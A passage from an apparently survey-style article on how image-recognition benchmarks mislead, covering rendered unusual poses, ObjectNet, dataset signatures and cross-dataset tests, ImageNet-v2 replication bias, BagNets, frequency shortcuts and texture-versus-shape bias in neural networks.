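Two things weaken this verdict a little. Only three of the five systems in the 2008 paper have close relatives among the 2011 systems: SLF, PHOW and Geometric Blur. Pinto and colleagues also used SIFT on a fixed grid with a single patch size, which ties each feature to one place and one scale, much as in the V1-like model. A system that searches two pictures for matching SIFT patches might have coped better.

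LeCun and colleagues agreed that the link between objects and backgrounds in Caltech-101 was a concern, and that the success of the "toy" model suggested a higher baseline for a good score. The two sides mainly disagreed about whether the benchmark had misled anyone.

### Deep networks on rendered objects

SLF later lost its lead. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, made the task much harder still. Their 5,760 pictures showed 64 objects in eight categories, such as fruits, tables and faces, on unrelated natural scenes. At the lowest of three difficulty levels, position, size and orientation were fixed. At the highest, objects could turn by up to 180 degrees on every axis, change size by a factor of 2.5 and move across the whole frame.

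They gave the same test to people, computer models and linear classifiers trained on recordings from monkeys' brains. A classifier trained on recordings from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the highest stage of the visual pathway for objects, performed about as well as people at every level of variation. A similar classifier trained on recordings from V4, an earlier stage, did about as well at low variation, but its performance fell quickly as variation increased.

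The V1-like model, SIFT and HMAX, a model closely related to SLF, also came close to human accuracy at low variation, but all of them fell far behind at high variation. A four-layer neural network matched the inferior temporal recordings even at the highest level of variation. Yamins and colleagues had selected its design using pictures of entirely different objects, so it had not simply been tuned to the test.

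The Caltech-101 results did not show whether the V1-like model needs informative backgrounds to do well. At low variation, the model came close to human accuracy even though the backgrounds were unrelated to the objects. Fixed views alone can therefore make a simple system look good, at least with eight categories.

In the tests above, the classifier learned from pictures that varied as much as the test pictures. Later studies tested networks on variation that their training pictures lacked or rarely showed. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 already trained networks on rendered objects in poses that are rare in photographs, such as an upside-down tractor. A network can fail this test because it lacks a general mechanism for invariance or because it has never seen such a pose, and the score does not distinguish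 between the two.

Accuracy was 14.5 to 45.5 points lower on unusual poses than on nearly upright ones, with an average drop of 29.5 points. Networks trained on very large image sets generally did better. The most robust, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, was trained on 300 million images. All the networks did worst on objects rotated by 90 degrees.

Abbas and Deny also found that a simple rule predicts the effect of combined changes quite well for most of the networks:

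P(correct when rotated and rescaled) ≈ P(correct when rotated) × P(correct when rescaled).

If a network is right 80% of the time with rotated objects and 90% of the time with rescaled ones, the rule predicts 72% for objects that are both. Accuracy therefore falls quickly as changes are combined. When objects were rotated on three axes and resized, the networks lost between 24.5 and 78.2 points, and the best was right only about 75% of the time.

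### Vision-language models

Models that learn from both images and text have narrowed the gap, though unevenly. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 kinds of object without a background, upright and rotated, and asked people and models to choose between two names for each picture, so chance accuracy was 50%.

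| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, picture shown for 0.04 seconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision-only networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

The rotated pictures put networks at a disadvantage, because Ollikka and colleagues chose nearly half of them for EfficientNet's failure to recognise them and offered its wrong answer as the alternative. Even on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet had recognised, the vision-only networks averaged 80%, well below people's near-perfect score.

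Gemini, a 2024 model, already matched people on this test. Ollikka and colleagues could not explain why it did so much better than the others. All the models in the table are more than two years old, so their scores are weak evidence of how the leading systems of late 2026 would perform.

*Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could find the picture containing the same shape as a reference picture when the shape's rotation and surroundings changed. All the models scored far above chance but well below people, especially on flat shapes and when several things changed at once. On some of these tests, every model scored below 80%, while people were nearly perfect.

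*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) measured how well image models mark out objects from new angles. Every model got worse as the angle from the familiar views increased, with the biggest losses between 15 and 30 degrees. Only one model, TIPS, got worse by enough to pass the study's threshold for a breakdown.

*Rotated, but How Far?* (October 2026) tested whether models can judge rotation itself. Nine open-source vision-language models detected whether an object had rotated with an average accuracy of 84.2%. When estimating roughly how far it had rotated, they scored 39.2%, compared with 33.3% for chance and 88.9% for people. This is a weakness in spatial reasoning and does not imply that the models fail to recognise the rotated object, since a system could be perfectly invariant to rotation because it discards all information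 about the angle.

### Whether rendered tests predict performance on photographs

A system might fail on rendered pictures only because they look artificial. In 2011 Pinto and colleagues shared the concern that badly designed synthetic tests may not predict real-world performance. They expected better graphics to solve much of the problem, since rendered pictures would eventually be indistinguishable from photographs.

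The artificial look of rendered images does not seem to be a major obstacle for deep networks. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Inception-v3 correctly classified 83.2% of renders showing 30 objects in common views on a white background, compared with 77.5% of ImageNet photographs. The comparison is loose because the 30 selected objects may be easier to classify than ImageNet's 1,000 categories, but a network that could not handle rendered images would not score 83%. Ollikka and colleagues ran a similar check, in which their five networks scored between 91% and 100% on objects tilted by no more than 10 degrees.

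The size of the drop is harder to generalize to photographs. Abbas and Deny repeated their test with about 10,000 images from Common Objects in 3D, a collection of videos people filmed while walking around everyday objects. Accuracy averaged 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same categories, compared with 29.5 points lower for the rendered poses. Four of the networks did almost equally well on both kinds of photograph.

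Part of the difference comes from the poses, because a person who walks around a bench sees it from all sides but never from below. The choice of objects may also have enlarged the drop on the rendered set. Abbas and Deny used only objects that a standard network recognised more than 90% of the time when upright, so accuracy had a lot of room to fall.

So the smaller figure is probably the better guide for software that sorts pictures of furniture in people's homes. But a self-driving car may come across an overturned lorry, and average accuracy on ordinary views is not very reassuring there. The rendered test covers this case, which photographs rarely include.

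Ordinary changes of viewpoint can also cause problems for image models. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) used two collections of objects shown from many angles and found that every model it tested had some unstable viewpoints, where the model's internal description of the object changed unreliably. These viewpoints lowered the performance of other systems that used the descriptions as input.

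### ObjectNet

Barbu and colleagues introduced ObjectNet in 2019 to combine real photographs with the controls of a rendered test. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), it contains 50,000 images in 313 categories. Online workers took the photographs with a mobile app, varying the background, the rotation of the object and the viewpoint. This avoided relying on pictures from the web, where people mostly post the views they like.

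When ObjectNet appeared, the leading networks scored about 40 to 45 points lower on it than on ImageNet. The missing regularities may not explain the whole gap, because the photographs also differ from ImageNet's in other ways. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) reports a reanalysis in which the networks received only the part of each image inside a box around the object. Their accuracy rose by about 20 to 30 points, leaving a gap of at least 15 points.

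The reanalysis attributes some of this improvement to clutter, since ImageNet photographs are less crowded. But cropping also centers the object and makes it fill the frame, which removes much of the variation in position and size. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the original drop came from clutter and how much from a lack of invariance. The remaining 15 points also have more than one possible cause, because some objects look very different from typical members of their category.

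Scoring is also difficult because a photograph of a kitchen table, for example, may show several objects, and a network gets no credit for correctly naming one that isn't the labelled object. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) therefore recommends labelling all the objects in each picture, though it still describes ObjectNet as a great platform for testing networks in realistic situations.

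Researchers still use ObjectNet, usually in a reduced form. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which keeps only the 113 categories that correspond to ImageNet's, or about 18,500 images. Under this procedure, an answer is correct if it matches any ImageNet label that fits the object's category. *SigLIP 2* (2025) includes ObjectNet, alongside ImageNet, among the common tests for models that classify images from text descriptions without training on the benchmark's photographs.

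Scores on the categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet understate how much some of these models differ, possibly because developers have spent years improving their systems on those categories. In *Perception Encoder* (2025), the largest model of that name beats the older InternVL-C by 7.6 points on this reduced set and by 11.8 points on the full set. Its lead over the largest SigLIP 2 model is 0.2 points on the reduced set and 0.9 on the full set.

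## Telling datasets apart, and testing on a different dataset

Researchers can check a classifier by training it on one dataset and testing it on another that shows the same kinds of object, as they do when they test ImageNet networks on ObjectNet. A classifier that has learned what cars look like should find them in both datasets. Torralba and Efros ran this check on six popular datasets in 2011. They also tested whether a classifier could identify which dataset a photograph came from.

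### Name That Dataset

For the second test, Torralba and Efros took 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets, including Caltech-101, PASCAL, ImageNet and COIL-100, and trained a linear SVM to identify which dataset an image came from. They then tested it on 300 other images from each dataset. With the best of four kinds of features, the SVM reached 39% accuracy, compared with 8% by chance, and accuracy was still rising at the largest training size.

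Some of this is unsurprising, because the makers of the datasets had different goals. Some collected images of city streets and others of countryside, and some wanted whole scenes while others wanted single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cars cropped from images in five datasets. Accuracy was 61%, compared with 20% by chance. The most distinctive cars were side views in Caltech-101, racing cars in ImageNet, cars at unusual angles in PASCAL and cars partly hidden by small objects in LabelMe.

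They concluded that each dataset has its own "signature". The cars show that a signature can consist of things anyone can see, such as the choice of car model or viewpoint, rather than low-level properties.

### What a signature implies about the labels

A dataset signature is easy to confuse with a low-level regularity. Let *D* be the dataset an image came from. A signature exists if some property *g* of the image helps to predict *D*:

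P(*D* = *d* | *g(X)* = *v*) ≠ P(*D* = *d*).

The condition for a low-level regularity has the same form, but with the label *Y* in place of the dataset *D*. Neither a signature nor a regularity implies the other. Suppose two websites compress their pictures differently, and a researcher makes a dataset of cats and dogs from each. Compression then identifies the dataset perfectly but is useless for telling cats from dogs within either one. If two datasets both show every cow on grass and every boat on water, the backgrounds reveal the label in both datasets but may not reveal which dataset a picture came from.

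A signature can become a shortcut when someone merges datasets with different proportions of each label. For example, a merged dataset might contain 1,000 scans from a hospital where 80% of the patients are ill and 1,000 from a hospital where 20% are. A system that recognises only the hospital could answer "ill" for the first and "healthy" for the second, and be right 80% of the time. This is one reason to test for signatures in medical images. Dack and Dai (2025) did so with four popular collections of chest X-rays in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*.

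The extreme case is a dataset in which each label has its own source. *Fake or JPEG?* describes this problem in datasets for detecting AI-generated images. Many of these datasets have biases in JPEG compression and image size, and detectors trained on one of them, GenImage, learned to use those biases.

### Training on one dataset and testing on the others

In the cross-dataset test, Torralba and Efros trained a separate car classifier on each of six datasets, using 500 photographs with a car and 2,000 without. They tested each classifier on all six datasets, using 50 photographs with a car and 1,000 without.

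Plain accuracy would be a poor measure here, since a system that always answers "no car" would score 95%. They used average precision instead. The classifier ranks the test photographs from most to least likely to contain a car. Precision at a given rank is the share of photographs down to that rank that really do contain one. In its usual form, average precision is the mean of the precision values at the ranks where the cars appear:

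AP = (1/*P*) × Σₖ *k* / *r*ₖ,

where *P* is the number of photographs with a car and *r*ₖ is the rank of the *k*-th of them. With three cars at ranks 1, 3 and 6, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 = 72%. A perfect ranking gives 100%, and a random one gives about 5% in this test, because 50 of the 1,050 photographs contain a car.

In the table, each column is a classifier trained on the dataset named at the top, and each row is a dataset used for testing. Bold figures are for classifiers tested on the dataset they were trained on.

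| Tested on | SUN09 | LabelMe | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | MSRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | **28.2** | 14.7 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| LabelMe | 29.5 | **34.0** | 25.5 | 29.6 | 31.1 | 27.0 |
| PASCAL | 16.3 | 16.7 | **35.2** | 36.0 | 19.5 | 24.9 |
| ImageNet | 14.6 | 22.9 | 43.9 | **57.4** | 33.1 | 32.6 |
| Caltech-101 | 16.9 | 43.6 | 44.2 | 52.3 | **96.9** | 40.3 |
| MSRC | 21.9 | 24.5 | 39.4 | 42.7 | 42.1 | **68.4** |
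| Mean of the five other datasets | 19.8 | 24.5 | 32.6 | 34.4 | 26.7 | 26.8 |
| Drop | 30% | 28% | 7% | 40% | 73% | 61% |

The drop is the difference between a classifier's score on its own dataset and its mean score on the others, as a share of its score on its own dataset. For PASCAL this is (35.2 − 32.6) / 35.2 = 7%. For Caltech-101 it is (96.9 − 26.7) / 96.9 = 72%, which the paper gives as 73%, presumably because the calculation used unrounded figures. Averaged over all six classifiers, the score falls from 53.4 to 27.5, a drop of 48%.

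A near-perfect score on Caltech-101 is a poor guide to how well a classifier finds cars in other photographs. The classifier trained on Caltech-101 scored only 7.5 on SUN09, barely better than a random ranking.

The percentage drop can mislead, however, because it also depends on how hard each dataset's own photographs are. The PASCAL classifier did better on ImageNet, Caltech-101 and MSRC than on PASCAL, which made its drop look small. When Torralba and Efros repeated the test with people instead of cars, the PASCAL and ImageNet classifiers scored higher on average on the other datasets than on their own, so their drops were negative (−31% and −63%).

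Caltech-101 has the opposite problem, because its drop starts from such a high score. On the four datasets that neither classifier was trained on, the Caltech-101 car classifier averaged about 26 and the LabelMe classifier about 20. The paper's claim that Caltech-101 showed "virtually no observed generalization" is therefore too harsh for this task. It better fits the companion task of locating cars within the photographs, where the Caltech-101 detector averaged 23 on the same four datasets and the LabelMe detector averaged 52.

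Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015), in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, also criticised the percentage drop, because a 75% drop from a score of 100 means something different from a 75% drop from 25. They proposed a measure based on the difference in points, but reporting both scores would give readers more information.

On average, a classifier benefits from training on the same dataset it is tested on. The overall fall from 53.4 to 27.5 is better evidence of this than any single classifier's drop. Each of the six test sets has the same weight in both averages, so differences in their difficulty cannot explain the gap.

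Torralba and Efros also expressed this benefit by comparing the value of training examples from different datasets. For finding cars in PASCAL photographs, one LabelMe example was worth about a quarter of a PASCAL example. They estimated that improving by perhaps ten points would take ten times the 1,250 PASCAL examples available, or nearly 50,000 LabelMe examples.

### Four sources of bias

Torralba and Efros name four likely reasons for these losses:

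- Selection bias comes from which pictures end up in a dataset. One dataset may consist mostly of street scenes, another of whatever a keyword search returns.
- Capture bias is the habit, already described, of photographing objects in similar ways.
- Label bias comes from categories without clear boundaries. One annotator may write "grass" where another writes "lawn".
- Negative-set bias comes from the pictures that do not show the object. They define what the classifier has to distinguish the object from.

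Selection and capture bias can produce the low-level regularities that shortcuts rely on, but label bias can lower a cross-dataset score even when a system uses no shortcut. If a dataset counts only rear views of racing cars as "cars", as in an example from Torralba and Efros, a system trained on it can't reasonably be expected to label the side of a family saloon as a car.

Torralba and Efros tested negative-set bias by keeping each dataset's own test cars but drawing the other test images from all six datasets, without changing their number. Average precision for locating cars fell from 67.6 to 53.8 for SUN09, from 62.4 to 51.3 for LabelMe and from 56.3 to 47.1 for PASCAL. The detectors evidently mistook some objects in the new images for cars because they had not been trained to tell them apart. The ImageNet detector did slightly better than before, probably because its negative examples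 were already varied. Caltech-101 stayed at 97.7, which Torralba and Efros attribute to its cars being too easy to find.

The negative images can account for much of the drop in score when a classifier is tested on a different dataset. Tommasi and colleagues trained a cow classifier on a dataset called MSRCORID, using features from an early deep network, and its score dropped by 78% on other datasets. When they took the negative test images from MSRCORID and only the cow images from other datasets, the score dropped by 41%.

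In one of their experiments, a strong signature did little harm. ETH80 contains pictures of toys taken in a laboratory, and a classifier rarely confused them with MSRCORID's photographs. Yet a car classifier trained on ETH80 with deep features scored 90.9 on MSRCORID, compared with 100 on ETH80. With older, hand-designed features, it scored only about 25 on MSRCORID. For cows, however, the classifier with deep features scored just 5.3 on MSRCORID. How easily a classifier can tell two datasets apart is therefore a poor predictor of whether a category will transfer between them.

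### Harder images and more varied images

Scores may also drop on a new dataset because its images are harder, even when its makers tried to match the difficulty. Networks scored about 12 points lower on ImageNet-v2, a test set collected in 2019 by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as possible.

To match ImageNet-v2 to the original ImageNet in difficulty, its makers used selection frequency, the share of annotators who agree that an image shows the object on its label. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that this step is flawed because the measured frequency is noisy with only about ten annotators per image. If two images have the same measured frequency, the one from a pool of mediocre images probably has a lower true frequency than the one from a pool of good images.

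Suppose that annotators accept a clear image 90% of the time and an unclear one 60% of the time, and that eight out of ten annotators accept a particular image. If 90% of the images in its pool are unclear, the image has about an 85% chance of being unclear, and its expected true acceptance rate is 65%. If only 10% of the pool is unclear, these figures are about 6% and 88%. The first pool resembles the new candidates from the photo site Flickr, and the second resembles ImageNet, whose makers had already removed the bad images. Matching the two datasets on observed acceptance rates therefore let harder images into the new set.

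When Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again with 40 annotators per image, they got 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-v2. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 of the original 11.7 points remained unexplained. Shortcuts could explain some of the remainder, but not most of the original drop.

Sometimes the new images are more varied rather than harder. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, rebuilt ImageNet from LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, by choosing pictures by their captions alone. Networks trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 points lower on the new set. But CLIP, a model trained on images and text, did almost equally well on both sets, which suggests that the new pictures were not much harder. This comparison slightly favours the new set, because LAION's makers had used CLIP to filter its images.

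Shirali and Hardt found that pictures of the same category were more alike in ImageNet than in the new dataset, and that networks tended to do worse in categories where the new pictures were more diverse. They attribute this to selection bias. ImageNet's annotators saw each picture before accepting it, and could favour typical examples. A caption contains much less information about what a picture looks like, so choosing by caption keeps more of the natural variety. Typical examples also suited the V1-like model on Caltech-101, but Shirali and Hardt's experiment does not show that the ImageNet networks relied on low-level regularities.

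### Modern networks and web collections

Later datasets are far larger than those of 2011, and their makers often wanted them to be as diverse as possible. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated Name That Dataset with three of them: YFCC (100 million Flickr images), CC (12 million images from across the internet) and DataComp (a billion images from the web archive Common Crawl). They trained a convolutional network on a million images from each. The network identified the source of new images with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% by chance.

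They then added three more collections and tried all 20 possible groups of three. Accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%, and was above 80% for 16 groups. The other four groups all contained both DataComp and LAION, which come from the same web archive and went through a similar filter. Signatures therefore seem to depend strongly on how people collect and select the images.

The differences are hard for people to see. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4% accuracy, while a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

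Memorising individual images does not explain these results, since the test images were new. Liu and He also split YFCC at random into three pretend datasets as a control. A network could memorise which pretend dataset each training image belonged to, but it scored at chance on new images.

Liu and He also trained a network to tell ImageNet's test images from those of ImageNet-v2, a dataset collected in a careful attempt to repeat ImageNet's procedure. The network was right 81.8% of the time, against 50% by chance, so the two sets still differed in ways it could detect.

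To find out whether the network used low-level traces such as compression artefacts, they damaged all the training and test images in various ways. Accuracy was still at least 80% with strongly altered colours, 78.1% with heavy blur, 75.1% with heavy noise, and 78.4% with images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. They concluded that the network used more than such traces. They also took the features of a network trained to tell all six collections apart and trained a simple classifier on them. It reached 34.8% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, compared with 6.7% when the features came from a network with random weights. Learning to name the dataset had evidently taught the network something about objects, though much less than standard training methods do.

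### Removing colour, texture or shape

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, investigated what the signature consists of. They converted the images of the same three collections into forms that keep only some of the information, and trained a new classifier on each form. Random guessing would be correct 33.3% of the time.

| What the classifier receives | Accuracy |
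|---|---|
| The original image | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only, in grey | 79.2% |
| The image after compression and reconstruction by a neural network | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each pixel from the camera | 73.1% |
| Coarse structure only, in grey | 70.4% |
| A map of object types, such as wall or sky | 69.8% |
| A paragraph describing the image | 66.1% |
| A sentence describing the image | 63.8% |
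| Boxes with the names of objects | 61.9% |
| The pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| The average colour | 48.5% |

Several kinds of information can be used to tell the datasets apart. Outlines contain neither colour nor texture, but still give 73.2% accuracy. When Zeng and colleagues cut the images into 16 × 16 pixel patches and shuffled them, which destroys overall shape but keeps local texture, accuracy was almost as high as on the original images. The average colour helps mainly because YFCC's photographs are darker.

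These figures cannot be added up or read as shares of the signature, because the forms overlap. For example, a classifier given both outlines and named boxes did no better than one given only outlines.

The text descriptions are the best evidence that the collections differ in content. YFCC has many outdoor scenes and groups of people, while DataComp has many products on plain backgrounds. Zeng and colleagues also suggest that low-level traces matter less than content, because accuracy fell by less than five points when a neural network compressed and reconstructed the images. This is weaker evidence, since the reconstruction may preserve some traces, such as the softness of an enlarged picture.

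They acknowledge that their method compares datasets and cannot be applied directly to a single one. It therefore cannot show whether a benchmark's own labels correlate with outlines, colours or any other feature.

### Traces of the original image size

In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue that much of the signature comes from the images' original resolution. Typical image size differs between YFCC, CC and DataComp. Liu and He had resized every image and cropped it to 224 × 224 pixels, so they reasoned that the network could not directly exploit these differences.

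But resizing leaves traces. Suppose a program doubles the width of a picture by inserting a pixel between each pair of neighbours and giving it their average value. A row of 10, 30, 20 becomes 10, 20, 30, 25, 20. Every second pixel is exactly the average of the pixels beside it, a pattern that a very small filter can detect. A large photograph that has been shrunk has no such pattern, and its brightness can change sharply from one pixel to the next. This difference would help explain how a network with 7,000 parameters can beat people who look at the content.

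Saleknia and Sabokrou tested the idea with three kinds of network, which scored 84% to 87% on the original task. They then generated 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 × 100 pixels, a size most common in DataComp, and the networks classified 75% to 83% of them as DataComp. With textures of 640 × 640 pixels, a size more typical of CC, the networks classified 49% to 57% as CC. The networks had therefore learned to associate traces of size with particular datasets, but this test does not show how much they rely on size when classifying ordinary photographs.

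In another experiment, they shrank all the images to 112 × 112 pixels before enlarging them to 224 × 224, to make the traces of resizing more alike. Accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%. Shrinking also removes real detail, so the missing traces may not explain the whole drop. Liu and He had kept 78.4% accuracy at 64 × 64 pixels, though with 100 times as many training images.

Saleknia and Sabokrou also shrank each image, enlarged it back to its original size and subtracted the original. Networks trained only on these differences scored 88% to 89%, higher than networks trained on the images themselves. Shrinking a large photograph discards fine detail, so the differences include the edges of real objects, although Saleknia and Sabokrou interpret them as pure artefacts of resizing. The subtraction probably also makes an image's original size easier to detect, because a large photograph loses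 much more detail than a small one.

Traces other than size can probably also reveal which dataset an image came from. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues found in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) that JPEG compression and the camera model affect how popular vision models represent an image.

Saleknia and Sabokrou used clustering to measure differences in content alone. They computed features with DINOv2, a network trained without labels, sorted the images into three clusters by similarity, and matched each cluster to the collection it fitted best. Only 47% of the images fell in the cluster matched to their own collection. They concluded that the collections differ much less in content than earlier work had suggested.

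An advantage of clustering is that it largely ignores traces of resizing. A classifier trained on the labels was 95% accurate at telling original DataComp images from copies enlarged by a program that adds plausible detail, while clustering stayed at 50%. But clustering can also miss real differences in content. If every dog in one collection wore a collar and no dog in the other did, clustering might still group the pictures by breed.

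For this reason, 47% probably underestimates how well content alone identifies the collection. The classifiers given only written descriptions scored 64% to 66%, and a description of a street or a coffee mug contains hardly any trace of how a program resized the picture.

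## Low-level cues in deep networks trained on large image sets

A network that can detect traces of compression or resizing does not necessarily use them to identify objects. ImageNet also leaves less room for accidental regularities than Caltech-101 because it has 1,000 categories and more than a million training photographs, in which objects vary much more in position and pose. To find out whether the problem seen in 2008 persists in ImageNet, researchers have to test whether simple cues are still enough for a high score and, as with backgrounds, whether strong networks actually rely on them.

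### BagNets and small patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019), Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built what amounts to a null model for ImageNet. Their network, BagNet, is a version of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. They shrank most of its filters to a single position, so that each of its final features depends only on a small square patch of the picture. BagNet gives every patch *p* a score for every category *k*, and then averages the scores over all *N* patches:

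score(*k*) = (1/*N*) Σₚ *s*ₖ(*p*).

An average does not depend on the order of its terms, so BagNet cannot use the arrangement of the patches. For example, it can detect a beak and feathers but not whether the beak is on the head.

When BagNet used patches of 33 × 33 pixels, about 2% of the area of a 224 × 224 picture, its five highest-scoring categories included the right one for 87.6% of the test photographs. Random guessing would score 0.5% by this measure. With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, BagNet did about as well as AlexNet, the deep network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012.

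The V1-like model ties every feature to a fixed place in the frame, while BagNet ignores where features appear and so still works well when an object moves. BagNet's score shows that a system can do well on ImageNet without using an object's overall shape, but not that it can do so without invariance. Local evidence is also not always a shortcut, since a patch that shows a dog's eye shows part of the dog.

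### Frequency shortcuts

Another way to test whether simple cues suffice is to remove most of the information in a picture and see which categories a network still recognises. The Fourier transform splits a picture into waves, each with its own direction and frequency (the number of stripes across the picture), so each wave can be removed separately. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) searched for small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise a category, which they call frequency shortcuts.

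Wang and colleagues started their search with large blocks of frequencies. They kept a random 60% of the blocks, rebuilt a sample of training pictures from them, and measured how well the network recognised each category. After hundreds of trials, they took the best selections for each category, divided them into smaller blocks and again kept 60%. After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies (0.6⁶) were left. They then counted the categories for which the network still recognised more than a given share of the test pictures.

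| Network | Categories above 10% | Categories above 50% | Categories above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 22 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 33 | 1 |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 520 | 54 | 1 |
| CCT, a transformer with convolutional layers | 781 | 142 | 3 |

For hundreds of categories, 5% of the frequencies carry some usable information but are rarely enough for reliable recognition. The search may have missed some strong shortcuts because it tried only 5,500 selections in each run.

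It may also have exaggerated others. ResNet-18 scored above 90% in only one category, "window screen", where it recognised 94% of the filtered pictures but only 66% of the intact ones. Removing most frequencies tends to leave stripes and grids, which could make almost any picture resemble a window screen. The search would favour such a filter, because it looks for whatever makes the network classify pictures of that category correctly. Ruling this out would require checking how often the network also labels filtered pictures of other things "window screen".

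To see whether the networks rely on these frequencies, Wang and colleagues compared their performance on categories with and without a shortcut, using several test sets. The networks generally did better on the shortcut categories in ordinary photographs and in photographs with added noise, blur or fog. They did worse on the shortcut categories in ImageNet-R, which shows objects as paintings, cartoons and toys. Most of the shortcuts correspond to textures that such pictures often lack, so this result is some evidence that the networks rely on the shortcuts.

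However, CCT had by far the most shortcut categories and was still more robust than ResNet-50. The two scored almost the same on ordinary photographs (80.6% and 80.1%), but CCT scored 57.7% on corrupted ones and ResNet-50 scored 48.9%. A network can evidently recognise a category from a few frequencies without depending on them. Some of these frequencies may also come from the object itself, as with a zebra's stripes, in which case using them is not a shortcut.

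### Texture against shape

The best-known evidence that networks rely on simple cues comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), by Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues. They used a neural network to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of an aeroplane with the surface of a clock. Researchers call these cue-conflict images. The usual measure is

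shape bias = *S* / (*S* + *T*),

where *S* is the number of images that a viewer assigns to the category of the shape and *T* the number assigned to the category of the texture. All other answers drop out. People have a shape bias of about 96%, whereas convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly chose the texture. This fits well with BagNet's success.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identifies three problems with this experiment. The "texture" often includes colours and pieces of outline. It fills the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up local evidence can find it in many more places. Finally, the people in the study answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

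Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time. They took 50 photographs from each of 16 broad categories and showed them to 20 people for a fifth of a second each. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into tiles and shuffled them, using a 3 × 3 grid for global shape and a 6 × 6 grid for local shape. They weakened texture by smoothing small details with a filter that mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

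| Viewer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Disrupting local shape reduced accuracy by far the most, and Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in preference for texture. The two versions of ResNet-50 support the claim about texture. They share an architecture, but the one with modern training kept more than twice as much of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted. Part of this gain may come from training on pictures with missing pieces, which resemble shuffled pictures.

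The first half is harder to judge because the alterations differ in strength. In the study's measurements, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Even a network that used both cues equally would therefore be expected to lose more accuracy under shuffling. The basic ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy when texture cues were weakened, compared with 2% for people, so it depended on texture much more than people do, whatever its main cue.

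The results also fit BagNet's better than they first appear to. A 3 × 3 shuffle cuts the picture into tiles about 75 pixels wide and leaves more than 40% of all possible 33 × 33 patches intact, while a 6 × 6 shuffle leaves only about 2% intact. The basic ResNet-50 lost fairly little accuracy with the 3 × 3 shuffle and a great deal with the 6 × 6 shuffle, as would a network that mostly added up evidence from patches of this size.

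The choice of photographs probably made the networks look more robust. Burgert and colleagues mainly selected those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and such pictures tend to contain several clear cues.

The most important cue also depends on the type of image. Burgert and colleagues found the same reliance on local shape in networks fine-tuned (trained further) on Caltech-101. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. In aerial images of fields, texture is a large part of what defines the label.

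### Why conflict and suppression can disagree

Cue-conflict images measure which cue determines a network's answer when two cues disagree. This is different from how much the network's performance drops when one cue is weak, which is what suppression measures.

Suppose a network gives a category 3 points for a matching shape and 4 for a matching texture, and recognises an object if the right category gets at least 2 points. When shape and texture conflict, it always chooses the category that matches the texture, so its shape bias is 0%. But it still gives the right answer when either cue is missing, because the other is enough. Suppose a second network gives 4 points for shape and 3 for texture but needs at least 5. Its shape bias is 100%, yet it fails whenever the texture is missing.

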